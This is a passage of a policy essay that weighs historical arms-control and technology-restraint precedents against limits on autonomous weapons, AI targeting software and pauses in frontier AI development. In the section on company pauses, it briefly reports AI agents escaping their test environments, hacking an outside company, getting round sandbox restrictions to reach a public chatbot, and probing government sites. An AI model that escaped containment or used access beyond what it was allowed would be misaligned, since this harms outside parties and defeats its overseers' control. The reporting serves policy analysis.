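Past arms control offers more support for the Red Cross's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that attack people than for its proposed limits on area, duration and the presence of civilians. In Scharre and Lamberth's list of past limits, complete bans did far better than rules on use. The proposed ban is a complete ban, while the other limits are rules on use, much like the failed 1980 rules on landmines.

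Even the ban on attacking people is less clear than it appears. A drone programmed to attack tanks will kill their crews, and the Red Cross proposal would allow this because the target is the tank. Suppose software updates let the drone recognise lorries, and later motorcycles. No single update crosses an obvious line, but at some point a ban on attacking people means very little.

### Blinding lasers as a precedent

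Campaigners see the laser protocol as proof that states can ban a weapon before armies use it. CCW members adopted the protocol under their consensus rule, so the rule doesn't make agreement impossible. But they have not adopted a new protocol since 2003.

The laser ban held partly because no army had yet fielded a laser meant to blind people. It is probably too late to ban autonomous weapons before any army fields them. *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (Associated Press, 2026) cites activists who say that armed drones able to choose and strike targets on their own have been used in a few instances but are not yet widespread. Løvold cites press reports linking such weapons to civilian deaths in Ukraine.

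Armies also gave up little under the 1995 ban on blinding lasers, because they could still use lasers to dazzle an enemy temporarily. The equivalent substitute for an autonomous drone is one that a person steers by radio. But an enemy can disable that drone by jamming the radio, and an army would most want autonomous drones when its radios are jammed.

The precedent fits better if states single out a type of autonomous weapon that nobody relies on yet. One candidate is a weapon that keeps learning after it is deployed, so that its makers can't predict what it will attack. States might agree to ban it, as they banned blinding lasers, because they would lose little. The ban would not affect drones now in use.

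### Landmines and a treaty without the great powers

If the CCW stays blocked, supporters of a treaty could negotiate elsewhere, as Canada and its partners did on landmines. Rauf told Deen that the most committed states are increasingly prepared to do this. His model is the "Oslo Process", separate talks that produced the 2008 ban on cluster munitions. Whether they try this probably depends on what the expert group achieves by 2028.

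Judged by the number of states supporting it, such a treaty looks more promising than the landmine ban did in 1995. The campaign counts 98 states on its side, whereas 14 backed a mine ban in the CCW that year. Public opinion is favourable too, with 94 per cent of British respondents supporting a treaty to control AI weapons in a survey Løvold reports. However, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a treaty, helped to produce the survey, and respondents did not have to weigh the treaty against their own army's needs.

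But several governments that want an agreement don't want to negotiate it outside the CCW. In September South Africa called for a clear negotiating mandate and, in the same speech, cautioned against moving the talks elsewhere. Japan and South Korea stressed the value of including the major military powers in the talks. A treaty negotiated outside the CCW could therefore start with far fewer than 98 members.

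The landmine campaign could also point to millions of buried mines and their victims. Autonomous weapons have so far harmed many fewer people, or at least fewer in ways that anyone can attribute to the software. A treaty now would prevent more harm than a later one, but the evidence that usually persuades governments to act does not exist yet.

Events since 2025 weaken the precedent further. Finland, Poland and the Baltic states left the mine treaty because they feared Russia, which had never joined. Russia is also one of the main opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons. Its neighbours would have the same reason to stay out of such a treaty or leave it, and drones are probably more useful to them than mines.

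A treaty among willing states could still stop some armies from buying these weapons, and might make companies and allies of its members more reluctant to supply them. It would do little to protect civilians in a war between countries that had not joined.

### Scoring autonomous weapons

The four conditions that mattered most in earlier cases give a mixed but mostly discouraging result.

| Condition | Autonomous weapons in December 2026 | Most similar past case |
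|---|---|---|
| Military value | High and probably rising | Submarines |
| Clear line | Clear on paper, blurred by software | Bombing of "undefended" towns |
| Number of states needed | Large | Landmines |
| Visible breaches | Rarely | Biological weapons |

The military value of autonomous weapons is easy to exaggerate because people often quote figures for drones in general. US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, for example, has said that drones account for "most of this year's casualties in Ukraine". Deen also cites a New York Times report that drones have made tanks and helicopters largely obsolete at the front. But a person steers most of these drones. Autonomy would add the ability to continue an attack after the radio link fails and to use more drones than an army has pilots. Nobody has published a good estimate of this gain, but both sides in Ukraine have an obvious reason to want it.

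The September text improves the prospects for a clear line, since 128 countries now share a description of what they are discussing. That description is harder to apply in battle, because the same drone could count as an autonomous weapon in one attack and not in another on the same day. If an operator marks a tank and lets software guide the drone over the last few hundred metres, the drone is not an autonomous weapon, because a person has chosen the target. If the operator marks a wood and lets the drone attack any tank it finds there, the drone is an autonomous weapon.

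Because drones are cheap, a limit on autonomous weapons would need the agreement of far more governments than the few that agreed on battleships or Cold War missiles. It would need at least the United States, Russia and China, as well as Ukraine, Israel, Iran and the other countries that build armed drones. Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, has warned that the weapons could soon be widely accessible. If so, armed groups that sign no treaties would have them too. In Sudan's civil war, drone strikes on three of the country's states in a single weekend reportedly killed at least 19 people, 10 of them children.

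Breaches would be hard to detect, because an explosion looks the same whether a person or a program chose the target. This also undermines reciprocity. If two armies had promised not to use autonomous drones, each would have to guess whether the other was cheating and could mistake an ordinary strike for a violation. Britain and Germany made a similar mistake over the bombing of cities in 1940.

Given these scores, a general ban that the great powers obey seems unlikely. A ban on autonomous weapons that target people seems more plausible, because more than 160 states have given up anti-personnel mines, even though these are cheap and useful to many armies. Such mines are themselves close to autonomous weapons, since they explode when someone steps on them and no soldier decides whom they kill. The comparison is imperfect, though, because mines are distinct objects that an army can count and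 destroy, while a drone that no longer targets people could remain in service for other uses.

### Who decides to launch nuclear weapons

The most widely accepted limit on military AI is that humans should keep control over one decision, whether to use nuclear weapons. Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed this in Lima in November 2024, and both governments published the commitment. The United States, Britain and France had made a broader pledge in 2022, covering the actions critical to informing a nuclear decision as well as those needed to carry it out.

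Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November 2026. China's account, quoted in Catherine Thorbecke's column *The AI arms race has a new front*, was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more specific agreement, that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that month that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

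The 2024 statement is better than Bessent's version, which would cover far more than nuclear weapons but demand less of the people concerned. A human can be "involved" in a decision without controlling it, for instance by approving a list that software has drawn up. Neither side could hold the other to much under an unwritten promise with such loose wording.

The rule that "a person decides" resembles the restraint on poison gas in the Second World War, because it is almost as simple as "no gas". As with the laser ban, leaders also give up very little by accepting it, since few presidents want a machine to make this decision for them.

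The comparison with gas fails because a breach would be harder to detect and punish. Soldiers knew when the enemy had used gas, and their own side could retaliate with gas. If a government secretly let software launch its missiles, its rivals might find out only during a nuclear war, when retaliation would be too late to enforce the ban. Some governments also have a motive to automate, because they fear losing their leaders in a surprise attack and want to be able to retaliate without them. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter for this purpose in the 1980s, although by most accounts officers in a bunker still had to carry out the final launch.

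The commitment by Biden and Xi also does not cover anything that happens before the decision. A president might have only minutes to respond to a warning. If software has classified the warning as a missile attack, ranked the possible responses and recommended one, the president formally keeps control but has little basis for disagreeing. The 2022 pledge addresses this, but neither China nor Russia was a party to it.

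### Software that proposes targets

Decision-support systems raise the same difficulty far more often, and in ordinary war. The American armed forces use Maven, a system from the software company Palantir that helps them find and choose targets. It helped them strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. One strike in the war hit a school in Minab and killed about 120 children.

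People disagree about why. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* described press reports in which US officials blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its own findings by 26 November. Palantir maintains there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*.

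Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision in such strikes. The Next Web reported that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in this strike.

A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but that rate alone doesn't show that people failed to check them properly, because many people can work at once. A hundred officers sharing the targets over those 24 hours would have had well over two hours for each. The quality of the checks depends on how many people reviewed each target and what information they had, and the Pentagon has not disclosed either.

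If Amodei's description is right, a rule requiring human control would not have prevented the strike either, because a person made the decision. If old intelligence was the main cause, the same kind of error can happen without AI. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and blamed out-of-date maps. AI may still have made things worse by producing targets faster than staff could update the records behind them. A useful limit might therefore require a recent check of every target, whatever software produced it.

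The closest precedent is the attempt to spare civilians from bombing. It too restricted how weapons were used, and it depended on armies correctly identifying what they were about to hit. In 1940 bomber crews often missed their targets. A modern missile usually hits the intended building, so a fatal mistake is now more likely to be in the target list. Enemies in 1940 could see where bombs had fallen, even if they misread the intention, but an enemy today can't see the target list or the software that helped write it.

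An international treaty on decision-support systems is a poor prospect for now, because a country could not tell whether a rival was breaching it and could prove its own compliance only by opening its targeting system to that rival. A national rule is more feasible, because a government's own investigators can read the records. Minab will be an early test of whether investigators publish what they find.

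### When the supplier sets the limit

Anthropic sought assurances from the Pentagon that Claude would not be used for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that can shut a firm out of defence work.

The courts have disagreed about this. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, made under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer noted in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the September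 ruling still stood in mid-November.

The appeals court majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. This reasoning matters for other suppliers too, because a supplier can enforce a limit only if it keeps some control over its product after the sale. An army has a legitimate worry, since it can't plan an operation around software that a company might alter or withdraw. But if that worry always prevails, suppliers can only ask buyers to respect their limits.

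American agreements on nuclear energy are the closest precedent. The United States generally requires buyers to get its consent before they enrich the material it supplies, and it can stop deliveries if a buyer breaks the terms. But there the supplier is a powerful government whose customers usually depend on it, while Anthropic was trying to set terms for the government that regulates it and can buy models from its competitors. Its position was closer to that of the gunsmiths of Nagahama, who had little say in what the shogunate did with their guns.

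Competition weakens the position further, because an army refused by one company can build the weapon with another's model unless the few companies with comparable models all refuse. Anthropic's conditions were also narrow. They covered weapons that act without a human but not software that proposes targets to a human, so they would have allowed the use of Claude in a system like Maven.

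## Testing the precedents on a pause in civilian AI development

Competition weakened Anthropic's position against the Pentagon and also discourages any one company from pausing work on frontier models. Since 2000, people who want to slow AI down have looked to history for evidence that developers could stop despite competition.

### The case from history

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made an early version of the case in "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", a 2000 essay in Wired. He feared that genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules) would produce things that could copy themselves. He thought defensive shields would be either unachievable or as dangerous as the threat, which left "relinquishment" as the only realistic choice. By this he meant limiting development of the most dangerous technologies and the pursuit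 of certain kinds of knowledge.

Joy's "shining example" was the American decision to give up biological weapons unconditionally. As he explained it, such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy to duplicate, so a country that creates them does the hard work for terrorists and hostile states. The same reasoning applies to frontier models, which are expensive to train and cheap to copy. But the United States gave up little of military use, and the Soviet Union did not follow its example. Joy also saw that companies were developing his three technologies for profit. He expected checks on them to resemble those for biological weapons, on a far larger scale. The biological weapons treaty was a poor model for such checks because it has no inspectors.

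In *Promise and Peril*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) replied that these developments were inevitable, and recommended ethical guidelines and oversight instead. Grace disputed that inevitability in 2022. She points out that American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterial infection, from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year. She adds that countries with very different cultures have held back from human cloning without any agreement. Even without opposition, people can be slow to pursue a valuable idea. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody seriously tried to turn it into a drug until 1939.

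Matthijs Maas's survey for Verfassungsblog adds military and state projects, such as radiological "death dust" and nuclear-powered aircraft. It also includes a ten-year American military AI programme to develop "machines that think", which the government cut in the early 1990s. Maas gives two more reasons why people undercount such cases. Some left no public record. In others, people assume afterwards that the technology could never have worked and that governments would otherwise have raced to develop it.

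Maas's point about undercounting is sound, but it supports a pause less than it seems to. By his own account, only a few of the decisions reflected genuine concern about risks, treaties, international standing or public pressure. Others came from cost, political instability or quarrels between institutions. The survey is therefore good evidence that technologies are not inevitable, but much weaker evidence that people can stop one because it is dangerous.

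### Were the abandoned technologies worth having?

Sceptics object that giving up many of these technologies took no restraint because they were unprofitable or not ready. This is true of nuclear-powered aircraft but mostly untrue of nuclear power stations.

The United States spent about $1 billion between 1946 and 1961 trying to build a nuclear-powered bomber that could fly for days without refuelling. Engineers never found a way to shield the crew from the reactor without making the aircraft too heavy, and a crash would have scattered radioactive material. President Kennedy cancelled the project because a militarily useful aircraft still seemed remote. By then, long-range missiles could do the same job. Maas attributes the end of nuclear aircraft to both risk and cost, but nobody can tell whether risk alone would have stopped an aircraft that worked.

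Nuclear power was already in commercial use. According to AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, construction costs followed the usual pattern until about 1970, falling by a constant fraction with each doubling of total capacity. Regulation and public opposition then slowed construction. Italy banned nuclear power, and safety oversight in the United States raised the cost of building a plant tenfold. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* estimates that some countries lose $1 billion to $10 billion a year, as well as 1,000 to 10,000 lives, because of this restraint.

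At least some countries gave up something valuable when they held back on nuclear power, even though it is uncompetitive in many places today. It is uncompetitive partly because of that restraint, since companies that build few plants don't learn to build them cheaply.

But they gave up little that a particular company could have sold. Many of the gains would have gone to the public as better health. AI Impacts thinks the biggest reason to question whether its cases show strong resistance to temptation is doubt about who could have collected the gains. AI developers can charge for what they make. A reader replying to *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, an essay on AI regulation, adds that a company can train and release a model within a year and probably break even a few years later. Nuclear power therefore suggests that a society can hold back a working technology for decades,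 but mainly when the profits are slow to arrive and hard to collect.

Restraint in nuclear power was also local. Italy banned nuclear plants while France built many, and the ban still gave Italian voters what they wanted. If a single powerful AI system could endanger the whole world, separate national decisions like these would not be enough.

### The 2023 letter and later proposals

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter called on governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not stop. More than 30,000 people signed it. No leading company paused, and Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, launched his own AI company that year.

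*Why They're Worried* (2023), based on conversations with some of the experts who signed the letter, found that they disagreed about the letter itself, which risks mattered and what to do. They shared a wish for their field to slow down and think about the consequences. That was enough for them to sign, but it did not settle what the six-month pause was for or what would allow training to resume. The biologists of 1974 had promised a conference to decide those questions.

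*Technology Speed Limits* (2026) gives an economic argument for waiting. In its model, society learns about a technology both by developing it and by letting time pass. Development is risky because nobody can undo it, but waiting delays benefits that people would rather have sooner. Holding back now preserves the option of stopping later if the technology proves too dangerous. The paper nevertheless judges the 2023 letter premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal from them.

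In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped from their test environments and hacked an outside company. The attack undermines the claim, made a month earlier, that stronger systems had done no significant harm. But six months without training in 2023 would probably have only delayed the problem, so the attack doesn't show that the letter was right about timing.

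Later proposals apply to more powerful systems and include more detail about when a pause should end. Many concern superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all mental tasks.

- **The Statement on Superintelligence** (October 2025), also from the Future of Life Institute, calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and strong public support for it.
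- ***An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*** (November 2025) is a draft treaty. It sets low limits on training because nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear, and it requires worldwide enforcement because one developer anywhere could endanger everyone. It warns that a pause of five years might be too short.
- **Plan A** (2026), from a group called the AI Futures Project, has the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence. They would pause development in 2035, when AI matched the best human experts, and restart in 2040. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) analyses the plan.

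A fixed date like Plan A's is easier to verify than the scientific consensus required by the Statement on Superintelligence, but it could end the pause before the danger has passed. The Statement's condition might never be met to everyone's satisfaction.

### Pauses by companies

Some companies have promised to pause under certain conditions. In September 2023, Anthropic adopted a policy of stopping the training of more capable models if its safety measures fell behind. The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* reports that the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026.

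Competition is the most likely reason such promises are hard to keep. In July 2026, senior employees of several leading companies signed a statement acknowledging "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they asked the US government to support a global effort to slow the automation of AI research.

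Accidents have done more than promises to make AI companies pause development. OpenAI halted some of its training after the July attack on the AI company Hugging Face, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). It paused again on 25 September, after an agent searching for information got round the restrictions on its test environment and reached a public chatbot. The Beijing newspaper 北京商报, in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), reports that the second pause covered training and evaluation of the newest models, and any use of them with outside tools. Customers could still use ChatGPT. The same article reports that Anthropic suspended non-essential training and moved about 150 engineers to safety and reliability work after incidents of its own.

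OpenAI said it would resume training "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and it expected to pause again (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Such stops are useful, but they are more like a factory halting a production line after an accident than a moratorium. They also share the main weakness of the bird flu pause, which is that the people who want to resume decide whether it is safe to do so.

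Grace guessed in 2022 that persuading the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories would produce a decent slowdown. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports his warning that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. The heads of OpenAI and SpaceX and the chair of Google DeepMind agreed with him the same day. But Amodei did not propose a halt. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) quotes him as saying that "progress will still seem fast".

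Even this much agreement led four AI subscribers to sue the companies on 18 September. They argued that the companies had illegally agreed to slow down, giving customers less for their money. The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down on its own, but say that antitrust law forbids rivals from agreeing to do so. Amodei had foreseen this problem and asked the government to mediate such talks or at least enable them. The Asilomar biologists never faced it because they were academics, not competing firms. A joint pause by AI companies would probably need the government's explicit permission.

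### Pauses by governments and courts

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* calls the result a licensing system in practice, even though an executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

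The withdrawal lasted only 19 days and applied to finished models, so it limited their release but not their development. It shows that a government can quickly remove a model that customers reach through the company's own computers, though it could not have recalled a model that people had already downloaded. Outsiders can't tell what standard the government applied. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its system for testing models.

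President Trump opposes a broader slowdown. Condon reports that he said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was far ahead of China and intended to stay there.

On 12 November four nonprofit groups, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco under California's law against unfair business practices. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) describes the suit as an attempt to block further work on the most advanced models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) relies heavily on the executives' own warnings, such as Amodei's estimate of a 25 per cent chance that things go "really, really badly". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic,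 Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful, including AI systems improving themselves and the development of superintelligence.

Courts have delayed research before. In 1984 an American judge blocked a University of California plan to spray genetically altered bacteria on crops because the National Institutes of Health had not properly assessed the environmental effects. The field tests went ahead in 1987. That case concerned one experiment and one missing assessment, whereas the plaintiffs in San Francisco want a court to stop a whole line of business. An order would also not bind Chinese developers.

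### Four designs compared

"A pause" can mean several quite different arrangements. The table scores four of them. For the ban on a dangerous capability, the example is models that can guide someone through making a biological weapon.

| | One company's voluntary pause | National licensing | US–China cap on training | Ban on one dangerous capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value forgone | High for the company, low for the world | Moderate | Very high | Low |
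| Actors needed | One | One government | Two governments at first, more later | Every developer able to build it |
| Clear line | Only if the company draws one | Yes, if the law sets a threshold | Yes, an amount of compute | Blurred |
| Visibility of breaches | Poor | Good at home, none abroad | Good for large data centres | Good for released models, poor for secret ones |
| Condition for resuming | The company's own judgement | The regulator's standard | A date or a safety test, not yet agreed | None needed, as the ban can be permanent |
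| Most similar precedent | Bird flu pause | Nuclear power stations | Washington Naval Treaty | Blinding lasers |

A voluntary pause is the easiest kind to start because a company needs nobody else's consent. It is also the easiest to abandon, because the company bears nearly all the losses while everyone shares the gain in safety.

Licensing is the most practical of the four, because a government has authority over the companies on its territory and can inspect them. The history of nuclear power suggests that licensing can also last. Regulators get blamed when something they approve goes wrong but get little credit when it goes well, so they tend to be cautious. AI Impacts sees this as one reason why regulators have held back technologies worth billions. An AI regulator might be less cautious if ministers kept reminding it about foreign competition. It would also find violations harder to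 spot, because a half-built reactor is obvious, while a data centre training a model may look just like one updating a search engine.

Like the ban on blinding lasers, a ban on AI help with biological weapons costs companies almost nothing, since they don't sell that service. But it is difficult to put into practice, because a model learns to help with weapons from much the same biology that makes it useful to drug researchers. A ban on AI that improves itself would also cover only one capability, but companies would resist it far more because they hope such AI will speed up all their other work.

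A cap agreed by the United States and China is the most ambitious of the four designs and the only one that restrains the main foreign rival. Like the naval treaty, it needs few parties and limits something large and hard to hide. It would also share the naval treaty's problem of rank. Chinese models have trailed the US frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, according to an Epoch AI analysis cited in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026). If both countries stopped where they were, China would have to accept staying behind, and it would probably object as the Soviet Union did to the Baruch Plan. If both could advance to the same cap, China would catch up, perhaps within a year, and the United States would lose the lead that Trump has promised to keep.

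### If rivals carried on

The most common objection to any pause is that a less careful competitor would take the lead. In CyberScoop's 2023 article *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?*, the political scientist Robert Trager gave a strong version of this objection. He said he knew of no case in which major powers had agreed to limit the development of a technology that they considered very important to their security and for which they had no military substitute.

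Counterexamples are hard to find. The ban on biological weapons doesn't qualify, because both superpowers had nuclear weapons instead. The 1972 American–Soviet treaty limiting missile defences comes closer, but neither country had a defence that worked well, and both could rely on the threat of retaliation.

Grace's answer is that AI may not be an arms race at all, because the winner might be destroyed along with everyone else. She illustrates this with a simple game. Building AI costs a player 1 unit. If anyone builds, there is some chance that both players lose 10. If they survive, a player who built alone takes 10 from the other. When the chance of destruction is 50 per cent, a player can expect these results:

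| | Rival holds back | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **Player holds back** | 0 | −10 |
| **Player builds** | −1 | −6 |

Each player does best by copying the other, so mutual restraint can last if both expect it. This result depends on the chance of destruction, *p*. Building alone is worth 9 − 20*p*, which is more than zero only if *p* is below 45 per cent. Against a rival who builds, a player gets −1 − 10*p* by building and −10 by holding back, so building is better whenever *p* is below 90 per cent. Both players therefore build regardless of what the other does if *p* is below 45 per cent, and neither builds if it is above 90 per cent.

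These numbers are invented, as Grace says hers are, and destruction would surely be worse than losing 10 units. If it meant losing 100, mutual restraint could hold at any risk above about 8 per cent. But a player who was sure the rival would build would still do better to build at any risk below 90 per cent. Making people more afraid of AI therefore helps an agreement that each side can verify much more than it helps a pause by one side.

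In the game, the two sides are equally far along and equally convinced of the danger. Real governments disagree about the risk, and a government that thinks the risk is small will see an ordinary arms race, as Trump's remarks suggest he does.

A short pause by the American companies alone would use up much of their lead over Chinese developers. If the Chinese developers kept their present pace, a six-month halt would shrink a seven-month gap to about one month. The loss might be smaller, since Chinese developers also learn from American models and would have fewer new ones to study. Even so, the objection that a unilateral pause gives up the American lead would become very strong within months.

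Pessimists also cite Britain in the Industrial Revolution. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) finds few past attempts to restrict technologies with comparable economic gains, and notes that England failed to meaningfully slow the spread of its industrial technologies abroad. Britain had banned the export of textile machines and the emigration of skilled workers, but Samuel Slater memorized the design of a cotton mill and took it to America in 1789. This is a good precedent for how export controls fail, but it is less useful for judging a mutual pause, because Britain was trying to keep the machines for itself and never asked anyone to stop using them.

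### Stored-up hardware

Another objection is that chips would pile up during a pause, so AI would advance suddenly once the pause ended. *Agreements Have a Clock* describes a danger that would arise during the pause. Even if every country complied, computing power would keep growing, so a country that decided to cheat would need less time each year to reach the level at which AI was frozen. Suppose reaching it would take 320 days with the chips a country could divert when the pause began. If its stock of chips doubled every year, then after five years, the length of the pause in Plan A, it would take ten days. Inspectors would have to notice and respond within that time.

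The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 shows how progress can build up during a pause. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing without a treaty or inspectors. France, which had not joined, tested its first bomb in 1960. In September 1961 the Soviet Union suddenly resumed with a long series of tests, including the largest nuclear explosion ever, and the United States followed within weeks. Soviet designers had clearly kept working during the pause, which had lasted nearly three years.

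The moratorium was still followed by partial success in 1963, when the three countries signed a treaty that banned all tests except those underground. Explosions in the air were easy to detect from a distance, and the countries could continue developing weapons by testing underground.

The objection is serious for a long freeze, but governments could reduce the problem. They could limit the production of AI chips as well as their use, though this would be expensive for the chip industry. They could also raise the compute cap on a schedule, so that developers used the new hardware gradually. Even under a fixed cap, AI would keep improving, though more slowly, as developers found more efficient ways to train models. That progress would make a sudden jump less likely, but it also means the cap might not prevent dangerous models for long.

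### Lost benefits

The precedents that show restraint is possible also show that it can do harm. The ban on strep A vaccine trials lasted about three decades. At 500,000 deaths a year, the disease killed some 15 million people in that time, and a vaccine might have saved some of them. AI Impacts thinks that deliberately infecting volunteers could have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month and saved many thousands of lives, but ethical rules discouraged such trials. Grace offers the vaccine case as proof that restraint is common, but it is equally good evidence that institutions can hold back the wrong things.

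A pause in AI would have similar victims, and nobody would be able to identify them. Medical research would probably go more slowly than it otherwise would. How much is lost would depend heavily on how the pause was designed. *The Closing Window* does not treat existing AI systems as catastrophically dangerous, and the regime it describes would let people keep using them. Companies and researchers would lose only the improvements that new models would have brought, and many have barely begun to exploit the models they have. Grace also suggests moving effort to narrower systems for medicine, which need not have the general abilities that worry people.

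Delaying advanced AI by a few years would sacrifice far less of its benefit than giving it up altogether. If the chance of disaster is substantial and a pause reduces it noticeably, a delay of a few years seems worthwhile. But a pause would help much less if researchers learn little about safety without more powerful models to study. Grace takes this possibility seriously and knows of no decisive analysis either way.

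### Powers that outlast the pause

People who fear government more than AI object that a pause would require intrusive powers, and that officials would keep them. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* replies that existing institutions have already held back several technologies for decades. Countries restricted nuclear power through ordinary laws and regulators. Scientists and activists blocked most research on geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet, although no law explicitly forbids it. Neither case led to a police state. The essay adds that preventing an invention is much easier than stopping an existing one from spreading.

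This answer works for licensing and for a high limit on training, since both would affect a few very large companies. It is less convincing for the strictest proposals. The draft treaty on superintelligence would monitor even small groups of chips and restrict research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* notes that few people can currently advance the frontier, so a government might need to watch only them. But it also predicts that AI will take over much of the research. Inspectors would then have to monitor what computers were doing in many more places.

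Nuclear secrecy supports the objectors, since much of the control over atomic information that the US government gained in 1946 remains in force 80 years later. The 1899 ban on bombing from balloons had an expiry date, and several powers later declined to renew it. An expiry date on an AI pause would help protect citizens from permanent controls by giving governments the same choice. But it could also end the pause just as the technology became most dangerous.

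Governments can act arbitrarily without emergency powers. The Commerce Department withdrew Anthropic's models in June under existing export law. A licensing statute with published standards and a right of appeal would restrict officials more than current law does.
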